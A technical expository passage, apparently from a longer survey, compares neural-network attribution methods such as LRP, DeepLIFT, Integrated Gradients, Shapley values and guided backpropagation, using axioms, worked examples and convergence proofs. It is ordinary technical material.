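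The reply is harder to accept when the networks differ only in the order in which they multiply the same numbers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. The attributions are (6, 6, 12) if the product is computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, but (12, 6, 6) if it is computed as x₁(x₂x₃). Setting any one of the three inputs to zero removes the whole 24, so their roles are equal at this input, and a programmer may choose the brackets for speed. The paper also reports that the attributions differed between the two orders in small trained networks with a simplified form of attention that allows both.

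Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations, provides a similar test. Once training is over, it only multiplies by a constant and adds another, so software can fold it into the linear layer before it. With weight w and bias b in the linear layer, a stored mean μ and variance σ, a learned scale γ, a learned offset β and a small stabilizer ε, the merged layer has

w′ = γw / √(σ + ε) and b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ + ε) + β

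Folding a normalization layer into the linear layer before it does not change the network's output, but it can reverse an explanation. Suppose a linear layer computes h = b − 3a, normalization multiplies h by −1, and a ReLU follows. At a = b = 1, h is −2 and the output is 2. Applied to each layer separately, the z-plus rule passes all the relevance to h, since −1 times −2 is positive, and then to b, the only input that contributed positively to h. This credits b even though b lowered the output. After folding, the linear layer computes 3a − b, and the rule assigns all the relevance to a.

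Pahde and colleagues recommend folding the layers first, a step they call canonization, rather than treating such discrepancies as information about structure. They report that canonization generally improves explanations, though how much depends on the measure of quality. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), which uses LRP to decide which parts of a network to remove, also acknowledges that LRP is not implementation invariant and may need a restructured network for the best results. Restructuring the network is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original structure belongs in the explanation. Canonization also covers only known redundancies, such as adjacent linear operations, so F and G would still receive different DeepLIFT attributions.

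The supplement to *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a failure that cannot be defended by appealing to the network's structure. The experiment places several images in a grid and connects the part of the network that scores a class to only one cell, so the other cells cannot affect the score. Inserting a linear layer into this network leaves its function unchanged, yet the z-plus rule then moves nearly all of the attribution to the disconnected cells.

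A network of three hidden neurons shows how this is possible:

y = ReLU(a) + 9 · ReLU(b) − 9 · ReLU(b)

The output does not depend on b. When a = b = 1, the output is 1. Z-plus uses only the positive amounts, 1 from a and 9 from b, so it gives a tenth of the relevance to a and nine tenths to b. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also favour b by 9 to 1, because they drop the negative signal that would have cancelled the positive one. The contribution of b to the output is zero, even if one can say that the network read b before discarding it. LRP-epsilon and DeepLIFT pass relevance back through the same three neurons and correctly give b zero, because they keep the −9 that cancels the 9.

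## How each method divides the output among the inputs

A counterexample shows only that one method fails on one network. To compare methods more generally, researchers have set requirements for how any method should divide an output among its inputs, then checked which methods meet them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their requirements from game theory. Deng and colleagues, whose study-room function appeared earlier, instead broke the output into pieces and traced which inputs each method assigns them to. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule passes under one scheme and fails under the other.

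### Three axioms and a missing fourth

Lundberg and Lee noticed that several methods produce the same kind of explanation. Each input i is either present (z_i = 1) or absent (z_i = 0), and the explanation is a sum:

g(z) = a_0 + Σ_i a_i z_i

Here a_i is the attribution of input i, and a_0 is the output when every input is absent. They call such methods additive, and count LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier ways of estimating Shapley values among them. They want an additive method to have three properties:

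- Local accuracy: with the actual inputs present, the sum equals the network's output. This is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: an input that is already absent, such as a word that does not occur in the text, gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

Write f(S) for the output when only the inputs in S are present. Consistency compares two models f and f′. If

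f′(S ∪ {i}) − f′(S) ≥ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

for every set S of the other inputs, then a_i for f′ must be at least a_i for f.

According to Lundberg and Lee, only the Shapley value has all three properties. They relied on Peyton Young's 1985 theorem for cooperative games, which also assumes symmetry. Symmetry means that two inputs receive the same attribution if they make the same difference to every set of the others. Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency already implies symmetry, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves this with a rule that removes the inputs one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the drop in output it causes. The credits add up to the total change, and absent inputs get zero. The rule is also consistent, because each credit is one of the differences that the consistency axiom compares. But it violates symmetry.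 For example, two inputs are interchangeable if the output is 3 with both present, 1 with either alone, and 0 with neither. The rule gives 2 to the input removed first and 1 to the other, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

Adding symmetry to the list fixes the theorem, but van Batenburg has to restrict both symmetry and consistency to inputs that are present. Without the restriction, symmetry can contradict missingness.

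The gap matters because people cite the theorem as proof that other methods are inconsistent, without looking for an actual inconsistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that Saabas values, an attribution method for decision trees, "must violate consistency" because they add up correctly but do not average over all orders, and so differ from the Shapley value. But the fixed-order rule doesn't average over all orders either, and it is consistent. Saabas values may well be inconsistent, since the order comes from the tree and can change when the tree does, but showing this requires a separate argument.

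### What LRP-epsilon, DeepLIFT and LIME break

All three methods satisfy missingness, so the differences lie in the other two axioms.

LRP-epsilon can break both. Lundberg and Lee treat LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. In a network with biases, there may be no input that produces those activations, so the attributions may not add up to the change from any real baseline. In the network F of the previous section, at the input (3, 1), LRP-epsilon gives (3, −1) if the bias is assigned a share of the relevance. These attributions add up to 2, but the output rises only from 0 to 1. LRP-epsilon also breaks consistency on the networks 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and 0.1x at x = 2. The input raises the output by 1 in the first network and by 0.2 in the second, but LRP-epsilon gives it 0 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

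DeepLIFT's Rescale rule satisfies local accuracy by construction. Lundberg and Lee infer that it must violate consistency because it doesn't produce the Shapley value. That argument needs symmetry, but its conclusion is correct regardless. F and G compute the same function, so x₁ contributes equally in both whatever the value of x₂, yet Rescale attributes 2 to x₁ in G and 1.5 in F.

LIME fits a line to samples, and the line need not pass through the output it is supposed to explain. Take the study-room function,

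f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

and fit a linear model to all eight combinations of present and absent objects with equal weight. The coefficients are 3.5 for the book and 0.5 each for the desk and the lamp, with a constant of −0.5. With everything present the line gives 4, and the true output is 5. Consistency survives in this idealised version, since each coefficient is an average of the differences that the object makes. It need not survive random sampling, where two runs on one model can disagree.

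Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the fit return the Shapley value. For a sample with k of M inputs present, the weight is

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M, and there is no penalty for complexity. The weight is infinite when all inputs or none are present, which forces the line through those two outputs. With three inputs, all other samples have a weight of ⅓. LIME's usual weights instead favour samples close to the original, a choice that Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic.

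"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also reports two tasks in which people divided credit by hand. In one, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In the other, three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly together earned $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom when both are present, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The most common answers, among 30 people for the first task and 52 for the second, agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Because the participants knew the exact rules, this is better evidence than asking whether a heat map looks right. But it measures what people consider a fair split, which need not match how a network computes its output.

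### Splitting the output into effects

The axioms restrict the totals a method hands out, but do not say which part of the output an input is being credited for. Deng and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a Taylor expansion around the baseline b. The expansion writes the output as a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of powers of the distances x_i − b_i. A term such as 3(x₁ − b₁)² involves one input, and 4(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)² involves two. Grouping the terms by the inputs that occur in them gives

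f(x) = f(b) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

where ψ(i) is the independent effect of input i, and J(S) is the interaction effect of a set S of two or more inputs.

Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that requires only outputs and no derivatives. For two inputs it is

J = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For the neuron ReLU(3a − b) with a = b = 1, these four outputs are 2, 3, 0 and 0, so the interaction effect is −1. The independent effects are 3 for a and 0 for b, so b matters only by reducing what a contributes. The Shapley value splits the −1 evenly between a and b and gives (2.5, −0.5). Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to b and gives (3, −1).

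An attribution method is then a way of assigning shares of each effect to the inputs. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for assigning them. The method should leave little of the output unexplained. It should give no part of an effect to an input that isn't involved in it. The shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

With a baseline of zero, the study-room function has only two effects. The book has an independent effect of 3, and all three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. These add up to the output of 5.

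| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Occlusion, one object at a time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Occlusion, book and desk in one patch | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

The derivative with respect to the book is 3 + 2 · desk · lamp, which is 5 at this input, and the derivatives with respect to the desk and the lamp are both 2. Integrated Gradients increases all three variables together from 0 to 1 and averages the derivatives along the way. At point t, the derivatives are 3 + 2t² for the book and 2t² for each of the others, which average 3⅔ and ⅔. The Shapley values are the same, because the interaction effect appears when the last of the three objects is added, and each object is last in a third of the orders.

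### Verdicts on fourteen methods

Four of the fourteen methods are new here. Patch occlusion blanks a whole patch and gives every pixel in it the full drop in output. Prediction Difference averages the drop over several replacement values. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small components of a network and chains them together as DeepLIFT does.

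| Methods | Little left unexplained | Nothing to uninvolved inputs | Each effect shared in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-epsilon, Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |
| LRP-alpha-beta, Deep Taylor | yes | no | yes |
| One-at-a-time occlusion, Prediction Difference | yes | yes | no |
| Patch occlusion | yes | no | no |
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients | yes | yes | yes |
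| DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep SHAP | yes | yes | yes |

Gradient times input keeps one first-order term per input and drops everything else. LRP-epsilon does the same on ReLU networks, where Ancona and colleagues had proved the two methods identical. Grad-CAM does it in the last convolutional layer, since it treats the rest of the network as a linear function of the channel averages. (The analysis leaves out Grad-CAM's final ReLU.)

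LRP-alpha-beta assigns one fixed multiple of a neuron's whole change to the inputs that push it up and another to the inputs that push it down. The whole change includes interactions among the downward inputs alone, so the upward inputs receive part of an effect they did not contribute to, and vice versa. An input's independent effect can also be assigned to other inputs. With a bias of 1, the example neuron computes ReLU(3a − b + 1). At a = b = 1, the independent effects are 3 for a and −1 for b, with no interaction. Deep Taylor (alpha 1, beta 0) gives a the whole change of 2 and b nothing, so b's effect of −1 is assigned to a. This calculation follows Deng and colleagues' version of the rule, in which the bias takes no share.

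Deep Taylor also gives (2, 0) without the bias, but in this case the result violates none of the three principles. The −1 is an interaction effect in that neuron, so a method may assign all of it to a. The principles do not require every input in an interaction to receive a share, so a method can satisfy them while hiding b's influence completely.

Occlusion assigns an interaction effect in full to every input involved. In the study-room example, it counts the interaction effect of 2 three times, so the scores sum to 3 + 3 · 2 = 9. If the desk and the book share a patch, patch occlusion also attributes the book's independent effect to the desk. These numbers are still correct as effects of single deletions and are misleading only if read as shares of the output, 5.

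Methods that satisfy all three principles can still disagree. If the joint term were 2 · desk · lamp · book², Integrated Gradients would divide it in proportion to the exponents and give (4, ½, ½). The Shapley value would stay the same, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal.

### The expansion point and the smoothness assumption

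Gradient times input and one-at-a-time occlusion give identical numbers for the study-room function, but the table lists gradient times input as leaving effects out and occlusion as counting an effect repeatedly. The listed faults differ because Deng and colleagues expand the function at the input to analyse gradient times input, and at the baseline to analyse occlusion.

At the baseline, the first-order terms are 3 for the book and 0 for the desk and lamp. A method that kept only these would return (3, 0, 0), unlike gradient times input. At the input, the first-order terms are 5, 2 and 2, the terms for pairs of objects add up to −6, and the term for all three is 2, so the total is again 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. Both methods leave out these interactions, which are worth −4 in total. In terms of the expansion at the baseline, they count an interaction worth 2 three times.

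*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier version of the framework, which expanded mostly at the input. It therefore criticised one-at-a-time occlusion for missing the interactions, the opposite of the later criticism. The error of 4 occurs with either expansion point, but the explanation for it depends partly on which point is used. The principles also changed. In the 2020 paper and in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the third principle was an unbiased baseline, because a black baseline favours white pixels even when the object is black. Of the methods assessed in 2020, only Expected Gradients satisfied all three principles. The 2023 paper replaced the baseline principle with the requirement to share each effect in full, and six methods passed.

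A more basic problem with ReLU networks is that a Taylor expansion needs derivatives of every order, and a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Deng and colleagues therefore analyze softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve close to the ReLU. But the Taylor series of softplus around z = 0 converges only for |z| < π, and the range is smaller for sharper curves that follow the ReLU more closely. Changing the input from a black image to a photograph may move a neuron's z well outside this range.

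The experiments by Deng and colleagues do little to settle the matter. In the 2023 paper, they compared actual attributions with those calculated from first- and second-order terms and found average errors of at most 2.69% for seven methods. However, the network was small, used sigmoids, and was trained on handwritten digits, and the baseline was the image itself plus random noise. In the 2020 version, the discrepancy on a convolutional network with sigmoids was 40.29% for Integrated Gradients and 32.76% for DeepLIFT. They blame the missing higher-order terms, which is plausible because second-order terms also approximated this network poorly.

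Much of the framework still applies when the model is not smooth, because the Harsanyi dividend defines each interaction effect using only the model's outputs. The criticism of occlusion, for example, needs no derivatives. However, the proofs for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale use a finer division of each interaction by exponents, which is not possible with a ReLU.

Deng and colleagues also report that methods satisfying all three principles usually better predict the effect of perturbing an image. This mildly supports the principles. They report that these methods also place slightly more of their highest attributions inside the box around the object, but acknowledge that this result concerns plausibility.

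### Two verdicts on DeepLIFT Rescale

Deng and colleagues analyse propagation methods one neuron at a time, treating the activations of the layer below as the inputs. For a single neuron, Rescale is the same as Integrated Gradients. The neuron's output y depends only on the weighted sum z of its inputs, and the average slope along a straight line from the baseline is Δy/Δz, which is Rescale's multiplier.

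To see how Rescale divides an effect, let two inputs change z by u and v. Every term in the expansion of Δy has the form c(u + v)^k, and Rescale gives the first input the fraction u/(u + v) of it. For k = 2 this is

c(u + v)² · u/(u + v) = c(u² + uv)

The first input receives all of its own term u² and half of the joint term 2uv, as the principles require. In the 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues interpreted the same fraction as a share of all the higher-order terms pooled together, and judged that Rescale failed because it gave each input part of the others' effects. Both readings give the same amounts, but the later one is fairer to Rescale because it shows that a correct division exists. In the earlier paper, they also judged that LRP-epsilon passed on approximation error and gradient times input failed, although a footnote treats the two methods as equivalent. They had analysed LRP-epsilon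 layer by layer and gradient times input across the whole network.

That difference in scope also weakens the favourable verdict on Rescale. A straight line from the baseline to the input generally becomes a bent path in the hidden layers, so Rescale's equivalence with Integrated Gradients does not carry over to deep networks. For example, a network that combines F and G to output F − G always returns 0, so neither x₁ nor x₂ has any effect. But at the input (3, 1), subtracting Rescale's attributions in G from those in F gives (−0.5, 0.5) for the combined network. These nonzero attributions break the principle about uninvolved inputs.

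RevealCancel and Deep SHAP fail in the same way on the difference between the two equivalent three-input networks from the previous section. Both methods give (0.125, −0.125, 0). So three of the six methods that pass do so only layer by layer. The proofs for the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients apply to the whole function.

Rescale can also break consistency even when it satisfies all three principles across the whole network. At the input (3, 1), x₁ has an independent effect of 2 in both F and G, x₂ has none, and their interaction has an effect of −1. Rescale splits the interaction effect evenly between the inputs in F but assigns all of it to x₂ in G. Either division satisfies the principles, because they apply to one network at a time and don't specify how to split an interaction. Consistency applies across networks, and requires the same effect to be divided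 the same way when the inputs contribute the same amounts.

Integrated Gradients also violates consistency, though not on F and G. One example is the pair of networks ReLU(3a − b) and 3a − ReLU(a + b − 1), evaluated at a = b = 1. Both output 2 with both inputs present, 3 with a alone, and 0 otherwise, yet Integrated Gradients and Rescale each give b an attribution of −1 in the first network and −0.5 in the second. If the weight of b in the first network shrinks from 1 to 0.8, b lowers the output less there than in the second network, but its attribution is still more negative, at −0.8 compared with −0.5.

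This violation is easier to defend, because the two networks behave differently when the inputs are between 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients depends on that behaviour, whereas consistency depends only on the outputs when each input is fully present or fully absent. Ignoring the values in between seems right for a word in a text, which cannot be half present, but less obviously right for the brightness of a pixel. The same defence does not work for Rescale on F and G, because they agree at every input.

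## Proofs about backward rules that keep only positive signals

On the small networks above, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP's z-plus rule gave some inputs the wrong attribution because they discard negative signals. Mathematical work on large networks suggests a broader failure, in which the map hardly depends on the output it is meant to explain. Maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution tend towards a copy of the input image. With the z-plus rule, the layers closest to the output lose their influence on the map.

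### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compared maps from VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, for a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution produced maps that showed a recognisable cat and were nearly the same for every logit tested. The gradient map was noisy but changed greatly from logit to logit. The usual justification for such maps, that a network is roughly linear around a given image, cannot explain this difference, because a linear network has no ReLUs and without ReLUs the three methods are identical.

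Their proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from all units of the layer below. All weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the network has learned nothing. Let y be a patch of the image, w_i the i-th filter, and v_i the weight that connects this filter's unit at that patch to the logit. The signal that arrives back at the patch is

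- gradient: Σ_i v_i · w_i · 1[w_i · y > 0]
- guided backpropagation: Σ_i max(0, v_i) · w_i · 1[w_i · y > 0]
- deconvolution: Σ_i max(0, v_i) · w_i

In the gradient, v_i is negative as often as positive, so the terms add up to noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive v_i, and only filters that point to the same side as the patch. The sideways parts of these filters cancel out, and what remains points along the patch itself. If c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ the length of the patch, the average of w_i · 1[w_i · y > 0] is

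(c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

The finished map is therefore a sum of overlapping image patches, whichever logit one starts from. Dividing by ‖y‖ gives weak and strong patches the same weight, so the map recovers the image exactly only if the patches also have roughly equal strength. Deconvolution leaves out the condition that the filter was on, so w_i is averaged over all filters. That average is zero, and the result is noise again.

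A tiny network illustrates the effect. It takes a patch of two pixels and uses the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter appears twice, once with v = 1 and once with v = −1. The two copies cancel, so the output is 0 for every image.

| Patch | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

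Guided backpropagation returns the patch, doubled, as the explanation of an output that does not depend on the patch at all.

The averaging works only if there are many filters relative to the size of a patch. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of a thousand filters to keep the error below 0.1. Local connections are therefore essential, because a fully connected first layer treats the whole image as one patch of about 150,000 numbers. Guided backpropagation on such a network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even after Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

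Deconvolution omits the condition that a unit must have been active in the forward pass to pass a signal back, but max-pooling partly restores it. Max-pooling sends the signal back only to the largest activation in each neighbourhood, which is rarely a unit that is off, because such a unit has an activation of 0. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random network, the deconvolution map changed from noise to a visible cat. Max-pooling is an imperfect substitute because it also blocks active units that have a stronger neighbour, and it sends the signal to an inactive unit when every unit in a neighbourhood is off. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the odd textures in deconvolution maps.

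### Image recovery in trained networks

Adding layers changes little when the weights are random. The signal that reaches the first layer of a deep random network is again roughly normal with mean zero, and both methods reproduced fine detail of the photograph on an untrained VGG-16. Trained weights are harder to analyse. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, so the methods recover only part of the image.

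Nie and colleagues argue that different classes still receive the same map because all units in the first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture. Their evidence is that two randomly chosen units had similar weight histograms. This is weak support because a histogram does not show which weight belongs to which input, so two units with the same histogram could respond to different parts of an image.

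The experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Nie and colleagues drew two logits at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, on both the trained and the untrained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed. This does not establish that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the class, as Nie and colleagues conclude, since a gradient can change merely because some ReLUs have switched, and a map that changes is not necessarily correct before or after.

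They also tested networks that mixed trained and random layers. With trained convolutional layers and random fully connected ones, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map as on the fully trained network. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomizing only a layer in the third block brought back much of the background. The map stayed clean when only a layer in the fifth block was randomized. Guided backpropagation also suppressed some background that a simple edge detector kept.

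So the map depends on learned weights, mainly those of the early layers. The paper's description of it as unrelated to the network's decisions is slightly overstated, because every class score is computed from what passes those early filters. But the map gives almost no information about which class the surviving parts of the image support. Results on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in which skip connections add a block's input to its output, were similar apart from a grid-like texture.

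### A product of non-negative matrices

The z-plus rule fails for a different reason. For a given image, each layer of the rule is a matrix multiplication:

R^(l) = Z_l · R^(l+1)

The entry in row i and column j of Z_l is the share of neuron j's relevance that the rule gives to input i. All entries are zero or positive, and each column sums to 1. The map for a class is the product Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n applied to a vector whose only nonzero entry is the class's logit. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that under fairly mild conditions such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of layers grows.

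Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

Z = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and another with all of it on the second, (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
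| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two vectors by 0.3, and both approach (4/7, 3/7). The two classes start with nothing in common, but after five layers their maps are indistinguishable by eye.

The general proof follows the angles between vectors. Every column of a non-negative matrix lies in the region where no coordinate is negative. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix only forms sums of these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie within the cone that the old ones span. The cone narrows from layer to layer until all columns point in one direction. A matrix of this kind has the form C = c · γᵀ, a column vector times a row vector, and for any starting vector v

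C · v = (γ · v) · c

The starting vector affects only the scalar that multiplies c. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes this scalar, except perhaps its sign. The direction c still depends on the image, because the entries of each Z_l depend on the activations. This helps explain how a map can fit the image closely and yet be nearly the same for every class.

The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. When two columns are at right angles, no input has a non-zero entry in both, so they do not mix. Fully connected layers generally meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, neurons mix only with their neighbours, so convergence is slower across the image than within one location.

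The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, which has sixteen. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half of each matrix's entries were zero. After about seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the limits of computer arithmetic.

Negative entries can prevent this. If the 0.4 in the example is changed to −0.4, the two starting vectors become about (−0.14, 0.12) and (−0.16, −0.18) after five layers, which are almost at right angles. But a matrix with a few small negative entries can still pull all vectors toward one direction.

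### A rival explanation

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed that LRP maps barely differ between classes. They applied the z-plus rule in all layers but the first of the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps for a network's three most likely classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes chosen at random from its top hundred. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the ReLUs and max-pooling switches, which determine which neurons can receive relevance and are the same for every class.

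If that explanation were right, the gradient should fail too, because it uses the same ReLUs and switches. Gu and colleagues accept this and list the gradient among the methods that do not distinguish classes. But Nie and colleagues measured far more change between classes in the gradient than in guided backpropagation, although both methods use the same switches. The same neurons may well be able to receive relevance for every class, but the amount and sign of the relevance each one receives can still differ. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation, and the matrix argument better explains why the gradient and the z-plus rule differ.

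### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained the small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used 200 validation images for all results. The methods they tested included LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, DeepLIFT and PatternAttribution, which the drawing of a cat had not affected in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues.

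To measure convergence directly, they replaced the relevance at a chosen layer by a vector of random numbers and propagated it down as usual. They did the same with a second random vector and recorded the cosine similarity of the two results at every layer:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, so the method has lost the difference between them. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths in total. In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each grid location.

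Only DeepLIFT and the proportional LRP rule did not converge. All other methods reached a median similarity of at least 0.99, with the partial exception of an LRP variant with large alpha and beta. For the z-plus rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so convergence is not limited to very deep models.

Two further tests used the networks' real outputs. The random-logit test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one, using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are and equals 1 when they are identical. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second test compared VGG-16's z-plus maps of one image for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". With each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their L1 distance, which is based on absolute differences, was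 only 0.000371.

The other was the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, from the last layer downwards. The same methods produced maps that remained almost unchanged even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Since replacing the last layer sometimes turned a z-plus map into its negative, Sixt and colleagues compared both the new map and its negative with the original and used the higher similarity. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

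A network might use the same pixels for two classes, so identical maps for both are not always a mistake. But a map that stays the same after the last layers' weights are replaced with random numbers cannot show whether the network used the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons the problem attracted little attention. Most test images contain one object, so a map of the object looks right for the predicted class, and an odd map is easy to blame on the network. The later layers may also matter little for some purposes. They give the example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local features are predictive and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

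The proof does not cover every method that converged. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution apply a ReLU to the signal itself, so their backward pass is not a matrix multiplication, and Nie and colleagues' explanation applies to them instead. For PatternAttribution's convergence, Sixt and colleagues had only a partial theoretical argument and measurements on a single set of patterns.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

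DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but lets them mix again at each linear layer. Write W⁺ and W⁻ for the positive and negative weights, and r⁺ and r⁻ for the positive and negative signals from above. For neurons whose activation is above its reference value, the positive signal passed down is

W⁺ᵀ r⁺ + W⁻ᵀ r⁻

A negative signal that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, and the matching rule for r⁻ also combines both signals. Effects that cancel in the network can therefore cancel in the attribution.

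Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing from DeepLIFT. In the ablated version, r⁺ passes only through W⁺ and r⁻ only through W⁻. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. The negative chain behaves in the same way, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The ablated DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z-plus rule, although numerical errors spoiled its results in the early layers of ResNet-50. This is good evidence that the mixing is the cause, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ in nothing else.

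The proportional LRP rule avoids this convergence because it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, and computing the gradient involves multiplying by weights of both signs. The claim that LRP ignores the later layers is therefore true of some LRP rules and false of others. The counterexamples above still apply to the proportional rule and DeepLIFT, even though neither converges.

### Repairs to LRP

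The most common fix is composite LRP. The presets that Pahde and colleagues list usually apply the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers and either alpha 1, beta 0 or alpha 2, beta 1 to the convolutional layers. One preset, however, also uses alpha 1, beta 0 in the fully connected layers.

With the epsilon rule, the last layers of VGG-16 regain their influence, and the maps change between classes and under randomization. But Sixt and colleagues found that convergence starts again as soon as the signal enters the convolutional layers. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) describe the result for a network whose last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid. The fully connected layers can scale the map up or down in each of the 64 cells, but the detail inside a cell stays the same. Such a map can show roughly which region supported a class, but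 its fine outlines are not specific to that class.

Composite LRP did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so every position in the last grid receives the same signal. The grid is only 7 by 7, so a few 3-by-3 convolutions can mix most of it.

Contrastive LRP, the proposal of Gu and colleagues, computes a second map for everything except the target class and subtracts it:

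R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Gu and colleagues tried two ways to obtain R_dual. One spreads the target's score evenly over all other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the weights that lead to the target logit. The subtraction removes what the two maps share, so the result depends on the class. They report that it did better than ordinary LRP in their evaluations.

Sixt and colleagues object that the maps converge as before. In the matrix example, subtracting the two vectors after five layers leaves about (0.002, −0.002), and replacing the negative value with zero gives (0.002, 0). Rescaling this for display gives (1, 0), which looks like a clear explanation although it rests on about 0.2% of the relevance. The remainder carries information about the class, but it shrinks with each layer. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance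 Propagation* (2019) adds an example in which penalties from two other classes reduce a hidden neuron's relevance to zero, so the subtraction credits the wrong input.

A related fix, contrastive Excitation Backprop, uses the negative weights of only the final fully connected layer. It also makes maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues expect this sensitivity to disappear in networks with more fully connected layers.

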